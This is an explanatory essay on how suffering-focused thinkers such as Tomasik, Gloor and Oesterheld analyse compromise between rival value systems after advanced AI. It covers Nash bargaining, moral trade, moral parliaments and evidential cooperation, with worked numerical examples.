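# Suffering-focused thinkers on compromise between value systems after advanced AI

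## How could rival value systems all gain from a deal over the future?

Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give preventing suffering primary or special importance. Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to the field describes strong negative utilitarians as aiming only to minimise suffering. Others with suffering-focused views count happiness as a good but generally give priority to reducing suffering, or combine a duty to prevent suffering with rights and other duties. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, so they favour the outcome with the most happiness minus suffering. Classical and strong negative utilitarians can disagree sharply about a very large future. A classical utilitarian can welcome a galaxy of flourishing minds in which a small share lead terrible lives, while a strong negative utilitarian would prefer an empty galaxy.

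Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft software engineer, writes about ethics and the far future from a suffering-focused perspective. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long run, which was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. In announcing the new name, CLR (2020) described its strategy as building a research community to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. On its *About us* page, CLR names reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus and pairs this with "a strong focus on cooperation".

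In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) supposes that groups with different values are racing to build the first AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning here AI capable enough that its controller could decide how the far future goes. The winner would impose its value system on the whole "future light cone", the region of space and time that anything leaving Earth could still reach. A value system is the set of ultimate aims by which a person, group or AI ranks outcomes. Tomasik assumes that the winner takes all without defending the premise, and allows that the future may instead hold many agents with different values. He argues that, if the premise holds, suffering reducers could do better by settling with their rivals beforehand than by gathering allies and trying to win.

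### Two sides with even odds

Suppose that deep ecologists and animal welfarists are the only contenders. The ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, with all the suffering in them. The welfarists want to cut wild-animal suffering drastically, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Tomasik scores each side's outcome from 0 if the other side wins to 100 if it wins outright. The sides are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected score of 50. This pair of expected scores is called the disagreement point because it is what the two sides expect to get if they make no deal.

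The welfarists then offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals and painless simulations of wildlife. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Neither side has changed its moral views. The welfarists still see no value in an intact ecosystem, and Tomasik insists that the case for compromise doesn't require them to.

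To see how far such deals can go, picture every arrangement as a point on a graph, with the welfarists' payoff W along the bottom and the ecologists' payoff E up the side. Fighting puts the two sides somewhere on a straight line from one total victory to the other, because a side with a probability p of winning expects 100p and its rival expects the rest. Deals can reach beyond that line. Their outer edge, or frontier, holds the arrangements that nobody can improve for one side without a loss to the other. Tomasik expects it to bulge outwards whenever two sets of values are not polar opposites, and illustrates it with the curve

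E = 100 − W²/100.

The ecologists give up little at first along this curve. Raising W from 0 to 10 lowers E by one point, while raising it from 90 to 100 lowers E by 19. At W = 50, the ecologists get 75 points on the curve, compared with 50 on the straight line. The deal at 60 each lies just inside the frontier, since W = 60 allows E = 64. Nobody has measured how much wilderness a deep ecologist would trade away. Tomasik chose the formula for convenience, and only the curve's outward bulge applies to other disputes.

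Tomasik credits the political scientist James Fearon with the same observation about war, that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly matches their odds of winning to fighting. Perfect information is a demanding condition. If each side privately rates its own chances at 55%, some points on the curve still give both more than they expect from fighting. If each rates its chances above about 62%, no point does, and they fight, although at least one of them must be wrong. Tomasik lists such disagreement over the odds among the possible reasons why animals so often fight over a prize when they could size each other up and split it.

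### Choosing one deal among many

Suppose next that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. Fighting would then give W = 20 and E = 80. Every deal on the curve from W = 20 to W = 44.7 leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting, so they agree to settle but disagree about which deal to choose. Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the feasible deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point (the outcome of fighting), in this case (W − 20) × (E − 80).

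| Welfarists (W) | Ecologists (E) | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.2 | 6 | 13.2 | 79.4 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 118.5 |
| 36 | 87.0 | 16 | 7.0 | 112.6 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Tomasik worked through the curve in small steps and put the best deal near W = 34, E = 88. Substituting the formula for E into the product and setting the derivative to zero gives the exact answer. The resulting equation, 0.03W² − 0.4W − 20 = 0, has the positive solution W = 33.3, with E = 88.9.

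Choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains rules out both ends of the range, since the product is zero when either side gains nothing. It also avoids the need to compare a point of ecologist satisfaction with a point of welfarist satisfaction, because doubling the scale on which one side scores outcomes doubles every product and leaves the best deal unchanged. At the chosen deal, moving one more point to the welfarists would raise their gain by 7.5% and cut the ecologists' gain by the same percentage.

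This rule gives the weaker side the larger proportional gain. The welfarists get two thirds more than they expected from fighting, and the ecologists get a ninth more. But the ecologists still get most of what they want because they were likely to win, and many people will find a settlement weighted by power morally objectionable. Tomasik dislikes it too but sees no way around it.

The model gives much stronger support for the claim that some deal is better than fighting than for any particular division of the gains. Any deal in the table is stable once both sides expect it, because a side that holds out for more wrecks the agreement and is left with its odds of winning a fight. Nash's formula selects one of these stable deals, and formulas built on different axioms select others. With three or more factions, a subgroup may also do better by breaking away from the general settlement. Tomasik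 cites the game theorist Sergiu Hart's comparison of three ways to divide the gains among many parties, which can give three different answers.

### Where the gains come from

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the wider idea in an academic paper, *Moral Trade* (2015), which defined moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In Ord's leading example, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty if Paul, who gives 10% of his, stops eating meat. Paul thinks that animals do not matter morally, but he will accept a small inconvenience to get several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord draws the same kind of graph as Tomasik, with a default point and a set of options above and to the right of it that both parties prefer. The default for Victoria and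 Paul is to carry on as before, whereas in an AGI race it is a gamble in which one side loses everything, which gives the parties further reasons to deal.

Much of the gain in Tomasik's example comes from diminishing returns. Both sides can satisfy their most important concerns first, and what remains matters less and less to them. This effect could be very large on a cosmic scale. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a majority with common-sense values and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies. If the majority has little use for more than one galaxy, both groups get close to the best future they can conceive of.

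Sides can also gain because they need different things. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to simulate flourishing lives and another that wants only to make paperclips. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon for steel, and the simulators need stars for energy, so they can trade. This works even for sides that are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50% chance of everything as much as half of everything for certain. Such a side can treat its chance of winning as ownership of that fraction of the universe and trade on that basis. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that sides can gain from different preferences about timing and location, since some people may care especially about our own solar system. They also describe "hybrid goods", which serve two value systems with the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who chiefly value wisdom might agree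 to build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

A deal also benefits anyone averse to risk, because it replaces a gamble with a guaranteed share. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and would gain nothing from a second galaxy. Her chance of winning a race for the universe is negligible, but a general settlement could give her what she wants while taking almost nothing from others. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has a 50% chance of dominating the other after an AI breakthrough. The winner would hold 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its holdings equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even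 split would give each side 5,000. For a risk-neutral power, the same gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, so an even split offers no gain.

The insurance gain depends on nobody knowing who will win. As the odds move away from even, the surplus in this example shrinks, and a power that rates its own chances above about 92% will refuse an equal split, though it may accept a more favourable one. This is in tension with some of Tomasik's own advice. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for too little, just as a start-up's founders may turn down an offer in the hope of a better one. Waiting can backfire, as it did for Groupon, which refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. A small movement that waits for more power also risks the race ending first, leaving a winner with no reason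 to bargain.

For suffering reducers, the most important gains would come from deals that resemble paying a factory to pollute less. Future factions may want to run vast computations, and some of the most efficient algorithms might contain what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, component processes that themselves suffer. Negative utilitarians could offer a faction indifferent to this suffering some of the stars and planets they would otherwise have had a chance of controlling, in exchange for its using slightly less efficient algorithms that do not suffer. Tomasik thinks they are well placed to make such offers because, although they need computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, they do not want to fill the cosmos with anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion about digital minds: if most people care little about their welfare but could improve it with little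 sacrifice, a minority that does care can secure a large improvement through trade. A rival who knows how much the minority would give up could also threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions, but a legitimate trade requires only that one side can make the change with little sacrifice and the other cares strongly about it.

People can gain from a deal even when their values don't conflict. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) concerns things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person acting alone may prefer to spend on private pleasures, but all of them may be better off if they together shift that spending to the goals they share.

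### When there is nothing to gain

If two value systems are exact opposites, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so the frontier is the straight line and no division of the future beats the gamble for both. Exact opposition is rarer than it looks, because people who are opposed on one issue usually share some other concern. Ord's example is a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control, each about to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign. Both would rather see $2,000 go to the charity Oxfam than have their donations cancel out. The swap can appeal to both even if each is fairly overconfident about their own campaign. If each thinks their campaign uses money twice as well as the other's, each sees the two donations together as a net $500 for their side, and still prefers the swap as long as a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than a quarter of a dollar to the campaign.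 Even two factions that agreed on nothing could save the resources they would lose by fighting, a loss that Tomasik's model leaves out.

A deal can also offer no gain even when neither side is hostile to the other. In a footnote, Tomasik considers one AI that maximises paperclips and another that maximises staples, where the first has twice the power of the second. Dividing all resources in proportion to power gives two thirds to paperclips and one third to staples. If both AIs are risk-neutral and neither values the other's product, they are indifferent between this split and a fight with the same odds. But both could gain from a deal if someone found a staple design with room for a paperclip inside. The staple maximiser could then offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources.

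Increasing returns are worse for compromise because they can make an agent prefer a gamble to a deal. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks its value grows with the square of its size. If M is all the available matter, half of it yields a value of M²/4, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, twice as much. The agent would need about 71% of the matter to give up that gamble, so two such agents with equal odds could not both get enough. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

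In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a broader doubt about deals between views that do not discount the future and are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. People who hold two such views cannot gain from diminishing returns or insurance, only from differences in needs and hybrid goods, and those gains may be small too. If each view's most efficient way to produce value is highly specific, a mixture will do worse by both standards than letting each side use its own share as it likes. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who both prize worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

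Linear views are unusual today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect more of them. People might adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI. Great wealth would also satisfy everyone's easily met wants, leaving further resources for the wants that remained, including selfish ones. Someone who bargains now may settle for goods that appeal less the more they have of them, but once immensely rich, the same person may care about every additional star. So Tomasik's model looks strongest for a bargain struck early, among people whose wants still have limits.

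For suffering reducers, the doubt matters less where suffering is only a by-product of what another faction wants. A faction that wants to fill galaxies with happy minds may value every extra unit of resources equally and still lose very little by switching to algorithms that do not suffer. Compromise is harder with a faction whose aims include suffering or require it, such as deep ecologists who want real predators hunting real prey on as many planets as possible and will not accept robots as substitutes. Each reduction in suffering takes away something they value, and the loss does not shrink as they grow richer.

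## Why prefer a bargain to majority rule or to maximising happiness?

A classical utilitarian who won control of the future would not want to create suffering, and would remove any that served no purpose, because it lowers the total they want to raise. Suffering reducers have more to fear from suffering that comes with a larger gain in happiness. Suppose one way of running a galaxy yields 100 units of happiness and no suffering, while a slightly more efficient way yields 103 units of happiness and one of suffering. A consistent classical utilitarian would choose the second, because its total is higher, at 102. Sotala and Gloor, who both worked at CLR at the time, write in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that classical utilitarians might risk or even accept astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if there were no other way to create even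 larger numbers of happy ones.

Lukas Gloor named the two sides of this divide in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay last updated in 2021. A value system is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. An upside-focused one places great importance on bringing about very good futures, such as a vast and lasting civilisation of happy beings. Because the terms describe what a view recommends in practice, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will usually count as upside-focused, but could become downside-focused if they came to think that good futures were very hard to achieve and terrible ones easier to prevent.

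Gloor's test case is a "flawed paradise", a huge future population in which 99% of beings flourish and 1% live in constant misery. People with upside-focused views rank it close to the best possible future. People with weakly downside-focused views rank it about equal to a future in which life on Earth continues as it is today and suffering never spreads beyond the planet. People with strongly downside-focused views rank it much closer to a future in which colonised space contains little but suffering.

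The ranking depends on how much a miserable life counts. If each happy life scores +1 and each miserable life −1, the flawed paradise scores 98 for every 100 lives. If a miserable life counts 100 times as much as a happy one, the score falls to −1, and an empty universe would be slightly better. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the score is −901. Gloor estimates that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as much more important than creating optimised happiness, perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more. He points out that such ratios mean little without specifying which happiness and which suffering are being compared.

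People on both sides could still agree to repair the flawed paradise. People with almost any values would favour helping the miserable 1% if the remedy left the other 99% alone. Gloor urges suffering reducers to look for remedies of this kind, because very few people would welcome one that prevented the suffering by preventing all the happiness too. In the galaxy example, a classical utilitarian loses two units out of 102 under the remedy. A classical utilitarian with full control has no reason to accept that loss, but one who had to reach a settlement beforehand might accept it in exchange for a larger share of the galaxies.

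A ruler who set out to maximise happiness might also misunderstand what happiness is. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even two convinced classical utilitarians could disagree about what wellbeing consists of, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Gloor worries about a worse mistake, in which an AI tries to make as many happy minds as possible without fully understanding that goal. Such an AI might create enormous numbers of minds in conditions that make some of them suffer. A bargain would give people who care chiefly about suffering a say in how to guard against this danger, though it would not remove it.

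### Four rules on one curve

Tomasik applied only the Nash bargaining solution to his 80/20 example, in which fighting gives the ecologists an expected 80 and the welfarists 20. The figures for the other three rules, included for comparison, are new calculations from his curve, E = 100 − W²/100.

| Rule | Welfarists (W) | Ecologists (E) | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecologist majority decides alone | 0 | 100 | Welfarists |
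| Largest sum, equal weights | 50 | 75 | Ecologists |
| Largest sum, weighted by power | 12.5 | 98.4 | Welfarists |
| Nash deal | 33.3 | 88.9 | Neither |

For the first rule, assume that the ecologists are also a majority of voters and take whatever they like best. They need nobody's consent, so they have no strategic reason to make even a concession that would barely hurt them. If the welfarists were the majority of voters instead, the same rule would give W = 100 and E = 0. The ecologists would then do far better to ignore the vote, because they have an 80% chance of winning a fight.

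Maximising the two sides' total satisfaction can give one side a reason to fight, even though it looks fairer than majority rule. With equal weights, the total W + E is highest at W = 50, where one more point for the welfarists takes exactly one from the ecologists. But the ecologists get only 75 there and expect 80 from fighting. If each side is instead weighted by its chance of winning, the total becomes 0.2W + 0.8E, which is highest at W = 12.5. The welfarists would then rather fight for their one-in-five chance of total victory.

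Any weight on the welfarists between about 29% and 47% would lead to a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and a weight of 40% would lead to the Nash deal. But finding those weights requires knowing what each side expects from a fight and how much it would lose from each concession, and anyone who knew that could simply bargain. The result of equal weighting also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the ecologists scored outcomes from 0 to 200, maximising the equal-weight sum would give W = 25 instead of 50, but the Nash deal would not change.

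These results count against one of Tomasik's suggestions. *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) proposes bringing people with different moral views together so that each side comes to share some of the other's concerns. Tomasik argues that if everyone came to care equally about ecosystems and animal welfare, they would choose roughly what two equally strong factions would have agreed to in a bargain. He concludes that both sides should welcome such blending as long as the mix of concerns roughly matches their power. On his curve, however, people who cared equally about both would choose W = 50, exactly what the welfarists already expected from an even fight. People who cared 80% about ecosystems and 20% about welfare would choose W = 12.5, which is worse for the original welfarists than fighting. An advantage of blending is that it needs no institution to enforce a contract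 into the far future.

W and E record how far an outcome meets each faction's aims, so none of these sums measures happiness in the world. An ecologist's score can rise because a forest full of starving animals survives, and the animals have no score of their own. A classical utilitarian would consider how happy or miserable every animal and person would be. They might side with the welfarists if most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, and with the ecologists otherwise. Classical utilitarians would therefore enter the bargain as another faction rather than as neutral judges, and the others may reject their aims.

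### What suffering-focused writers say about democracy

Tomasik considers democracy one of the best institutions yet devised for cooperation that benefits all sides, because people can oppose a policy peacefully, whereas opponents of a monarch or warlord often have to resort to violence. He also thinks democracies cooperate better internationally, since their leaders must prioritise public goods such as peace. Another advantage, in his view, is that they draw on more people's knowledge. Even where democracy leaves would-be autocrats worse off, he expects citizens to gain more than the autocrats lose.

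Tomasik's strongest claim is that "(power-weighted) democracy" should raise every party's expected value in advance. The power weighting matters because, in the 80/20 example, a single vote that gave everything to the majority would leave the welfarists with nothing, while a fight would have given them some chance of getting everything. A legislature whose members trade support across many issues is closer to what he means, and he lists such trades among everyday examples of compromise.

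Moorhouse and MacAskill, who do not write as suffering-focused authors, explicitly warn about majority rule. In discussing how humanity might reach a nearly ideal future, they point out that a majority could ban activities or goods that it does not especially value but that a minority values highly. They also note that democratic incentives may lead people to vote to signal allegiance to a social group.

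Other suffering-focused writers recommend cooperation without making a case against majority rule. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, contrasts compromise with all-out competition and suggests that two factions might each achieve 80% of their aims by agreement, but far less by fighting. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, looks for goals that suffering reducers share with people who want a flourishing future. His list includes making the political system work as well as possible and preventing permanent totalitarian rule.

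Gloor's argument in *Population ethics without axiology* is more ethical than strategic. Gloor holds that no objective theory of value settles which future is best. People who want to do "the most moral/altruistic thing" can defend different interpretations of that goal, much as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both claim to be fit. But Gloor thinks they should all accept a minimal morality, "don't be a jerk", and so respect one another's goals even if they expect nothing in return.

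### Those without a seat

Bargains favour those with power, and the beings with most at stake may have none. In the podcast interview *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion*, Baumann says that beings without political representation or power are at risk. He gives the examples of animals today and perhaps artificially sentient beings in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why the problem could persist. Many human groups won better treatment for themselves by protesting, striking and building movements. Chickens, of which people slaughter some 200 million a day, cannot do that. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though it might still be bad.

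Weighting values by power can be uncomfortable, as one of Tomasik's examples shows. He imagines a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves and does not want anyone to persuade him otherwise. Tomasik says a compromise with the farmer would still be more than 99% against slavery, because opponents of slavery have far more power over the future. But the same method would have produced a very different settlement in a society where slaveholders had most of the power.

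Majority rule has the same defect unless animals and digital minds get votes. Maximising happiness avoids it in principle, because a classical utilitarian counts every being that can be happy or suffer, however powerless. A suffering reducer could reasonably prefer a classical utilitarian ruler to a bargain among factions that don't care about animals.

Tomasik replies that although power affects the deal, it need not determine the aims people bring to it. Advocates can count every organism equally when they decide what to ask for. In the 80/20 example, W already reflects how well an outcome serves wild animals, at least as the welfarists see it, and the Nash deal raises it from 20 to 33.3. The animals' interests influence the deal through their advocates, but only as far as the advocates' own power allows.

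How much a small movement can get depends on how much others must give up to meet its demands. If the welfarists have only a 2% chance of winning, the Nash deal on Tomasik's curve is about W = 8.9 and E = 99.2. The welfarists get more than four times what they expected from fighting, and the ecologists gain a little too, but the welfarists still get less than a tenth of what they want. If they had no chance of winning, they would have nothing to offer and would get nothing.

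The curve favours small movements because the other side gives up almost nothing in its first concessions. That may be realistic where most people are nearly indifferent. Vinding thinks most people can agree that intense suffering is worth preventing if the sacrifice is trivial. Moorhouse and MacAskill's hope for digital minds also depends on the sacrifice being small. Tomasik sketches such a deal, in which a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners demand a ban. After a long fight, the legislature allows the algorithm only where the company shows an ethics committee a clear need for it. Although the robots never had a vote, the company then uses far fewer suffering robots.

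Gloor's minimal morality would protect such beings whether or not anyone bargained for them. New beings are at the mercy of their creators, and Gloor argues that even minimally moral creators would not endorse "might makes right" as an ideal. Gloor imagines a court in which possible beings can bring complaints against their creators. Minds destined for constant misery would have a valid complaint, even if their creators had also given them a strict preference for existing. The miserable 1% in the flawed paradise seem to have this complaint. But Gloor allows an exception for creators who acted on a defensible conception of what was best for possible people, and a classical utilitarian would claim that exception. A powerful faction could also ignore the complaint.

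### A parliament of moral views

A moral parliament would give moral views influence according to their plausibility instead of their supporters' power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it as a way for one person to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote.

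Newberry and Ord favour a rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Under ordinary plurality voting, a group with more than half the seats can dictate the result. With a lottery, even a small group might win, so the majority has a reason to offer it something. But an option with hardly any support would also occasionally win. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would see through this, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they believe it.

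In their example, a diner called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts many animals but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on eating pork. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pie, which she would enjoy most. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because 60% of the delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10% strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly oppose the curry. The pigs and clams are represented only through the theories that count them, but those theories have seats even if the animals' human allies hold little power.

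On Tomasik's curve, the outcome depends on how the seats are divided. If deep ecology had 80% of the delegates and animal welfare 20%, a lottery without compromise would give them expected scores of 80 and 20, the same as fighting, so Nash bargaining would lead to the same deal in either case. With equal seats, it would lead to about W = 60.8 and E = 63.1, whatever the balance of power outside the parliament.

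A person can also apply the Nash solution to their own moral uncertainty without voting, treating their credence in each theory roughly as its bargaining power. The main rival to both methods weights an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory, then picks the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord object that this tends to select extreme options that are very good under one theory and barely acceptable under another. The power-weighted sum similarly left the welfarists with 12.5. It is still unclear whether bargaining is better than every version of the rival method.

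Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament also has a serious fault. With three equally credible theories, delegates might collectively prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a series of separate decisions could leave every theory worse off than a different series would have. Negotiating all of life's choices at once would solve this, but nobody could do it.

Gloor suggests a rule that could extend this approach from one person to a whole community. People would work on whatever benefits all the commonly held moral positions, weighting each by the probability that people would adopt it after long reflection. Support after reflection would then matter more than power, but the powerful would still have to agree to the rule. Ecologists with an 80% chance of winning a fight would expect 80 from fighting and get about 63 from a parliament with equal seats, so they would accept the parliament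 only if they doubted their own values or cared about fairness for its own sake.

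## Why cooperate when no deal can be enforced?

People with rival values cannot yet sign a contract that would bind whoever ends up controlling AGI, but Tomasik thinks they should often help each other. In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), an essay on CLR's website, he proposes a rule of thumb that people should help those with other values when a small sacrifice would do them a lot of good, and should forgo small gains that would badly harm what the other side cares about. They should stop if the other side works against them. He thinks the rule matters more when the other side is more powerful, and that it holds even for someone who sees no worth in the other side's aims.

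### Two clubs at a fair

In Tomasik's example, the fan clubs of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, each consider the other's editor harmful. Both clubs will have a booth at a university fair. An hour spent on general organising brings 10 sign-ups to each club, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and its rival none. Each club gains one point for each of its own sign-ups and loses half a point for each of its rival's. The table gives the Emacs score first.

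| | Vi helps organise | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs works on its own booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Emacs scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever Vi does. The same is true for Vi, so each club ends up with 7.5 points when it could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

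The calculation changes if there might be another fair next year. Suppose a club responds to a year of defection by defecting the following year. The club that defects first then gains 10 points now but loses 12.5 next year, so helping is worthwhile only if there is at least an 80% chance of another fair. The threshold is high because a club gives up 10 points to provide 12.5. If it gave up only one point to provide the same help, an 8% chance would be enough. Tomasik doesn't make this calculation, but it supports his emphasis on helping when doing so requires little sacrifice.

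He adds several reasons that he considers weak individually. People feel gratitude and loyalty, and often return favours even when they have nothing more to gain. They also hear about who treats other camps fairly. Cooperation strengthens norms, as when many reluctant states joined the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in the 1980s and 1990s because joining had come to be seen as the right thing to do. And a person would have held the rival view given different genes and a different upbringing, and might still come to hold it, which is some reason to give it weight.

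Most of these reasons apply only when others can see what a group does. Tomasik still advises against cheating in secret, because getting caught once could ruin a group's reputation, though he admits there may be "a little bit of faith" in this. He also does not think being nice always works, and cites Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with congressional Republicans. In his view, Obama repeatedly made concessions and got nothing in return.

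An AGI race is a hard case for unenforced cooperation because it may have a last round. Each side has reason to keep the others' goodwill while the outcome is open, but a winner with permanent control would never need it again.

### Helping strangers who reason alike

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a reason to cooperate that could apply even to such a winner. If you choose to help other value systems, your choice is evidence that similar reasoners far away will help yours. Cooperating for this reason is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

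Oesterheld begins with a thought experiment adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, which explains that Hofstadter chose them because they think alike about strange problems. Each can reply C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the sender $5. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Each gets $38 if everyone replies C, but only $5 if everyone replies D. Yet whatever the others do, replying D pays the sender $5 more than replying C.

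Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter, so D is the right answer. Under evidential decision theory, what the choice indicates about the other participants also matters. Someone who reasons their way to C has learned that 19 similar people probably did the same. With these payoffs, C is better if choosing it raises the probability that each of the others chooses C by about 13 percentage points or more, since 13% of $38 is roughly $5.

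Oesterheld then applies this to the universe, which is probably so large that it contains many civilisations we could never contact. Some of their members presumably think about such problems as we do, and some of those will have different values. If they care about what happens here, and we care about what happens there, each of us can sometimes do the other a large favour while giving up little.

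A suffering reducer might live in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover might live in a world that already has most of the art she could want, but also has wars, blood sports and suffering wild animals. She could relieve much of that suffering with little effort. If the two reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to build the happy society is evidence that the art lover will relieve the suffering.

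Cooperators don't have to return help directly to whoever helped them. Oesterheld argues that each cooperator should pursue the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' aims, with weights that give everyone equal gains if everyone adopts it. This includes helping agents who cannot help in return, because a cooperator's choice may also be evidence about what agents who can help will choose.

Oesterheld expects the argument to matter little between people on Earth, because most people are not similar enough to each other and we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide. So ECL gives suffering reducers a reason to help the classical utilitarians they know, but most of the expected benefit comes from elsewhere in the universe.

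### How much weight should other values get?

While working at the funder Open Philanthropy, Lukas Finnveden gave rough numbers for people with what he calls universe-wide values. These people would base their decisions mainly on their effects beyond the part of the universe we can reach, if those effects were large enough.

If someone with a downside-focused view helps an upside-focused cause, their choice may be evidence that distant upside-focused people will help downside-focused causes. It is also evidence about what distant people who share the chooser's values will do. The weight the chooser should give to upside-focused values depends on how strong the first kind of evidence is compared with the second. If they are equally strong, both sets of values deserve equal weight. Finnveden sees a case for equality, since the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is much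 the same whichever values a person starts with, but he suspects that the choices of people with shared values are more closely correlated. He settles on the first kind being at least 10% as strong as the second, and so on giving other humans' universe-wide values at least 10% as much weight as his own.

Another of Finnveden's estimates favours work on suffering. Some people have a detailed and very human idea of a good future, but an idea of suffering that many aliens might share. If ten times as many actors share their concern about suffering as share their idea of a good future, and those actors' decisions correlate with theirs half as strongly on average, suffering-focused work becomes five times as valuable to them. Finnveden gives these figures as an illustration, and nobody can check what aliens value. The factor of five also applies to people who care about both goals. Someone who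 already cares only about suffering has no other goal to shift effort from, and the 10% figure would give them a reason to shift some effort towards other people's hopes for happiness.

### Objections to ECL

Many academic philosophers accept causal decision theory, under which distant agents' choices give no reason to cooperate because nobody here can affect them. Chi Nguyen's FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), includes a reply by Sylvester Kollin that uses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Bob has a slip of paper stating that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the statement is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist must choose Bet 1, because the past is already fixed and Bet 1 pays more either way. But anyone who takes Bet 1 shows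 that the statement was false and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

Someone unsure about ECL can still have reason to act on it, because far more is at stake if their choices are evidence about vast numbers of agents. This seems to let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dictate their decisions. Nguyen accepts that objection for someone nearly certain of causal decision theory, but thinks such certainty is unjustified. A weak link to each individual agent doesn't raise the same problem. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. This reply fails if either all the links exist or none do.

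Gloor doubts that large numbers raise the stakes in this way. In Hofstadter's game, a reply of C gives $2 to everyone, however many people play. But real cooperators have to divide their attention, as Gloor points out in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL). Adding value systems to the compromise leaves each with a smaller share, so the gains come from shared priorities and from each side doing what it is best placed to do.

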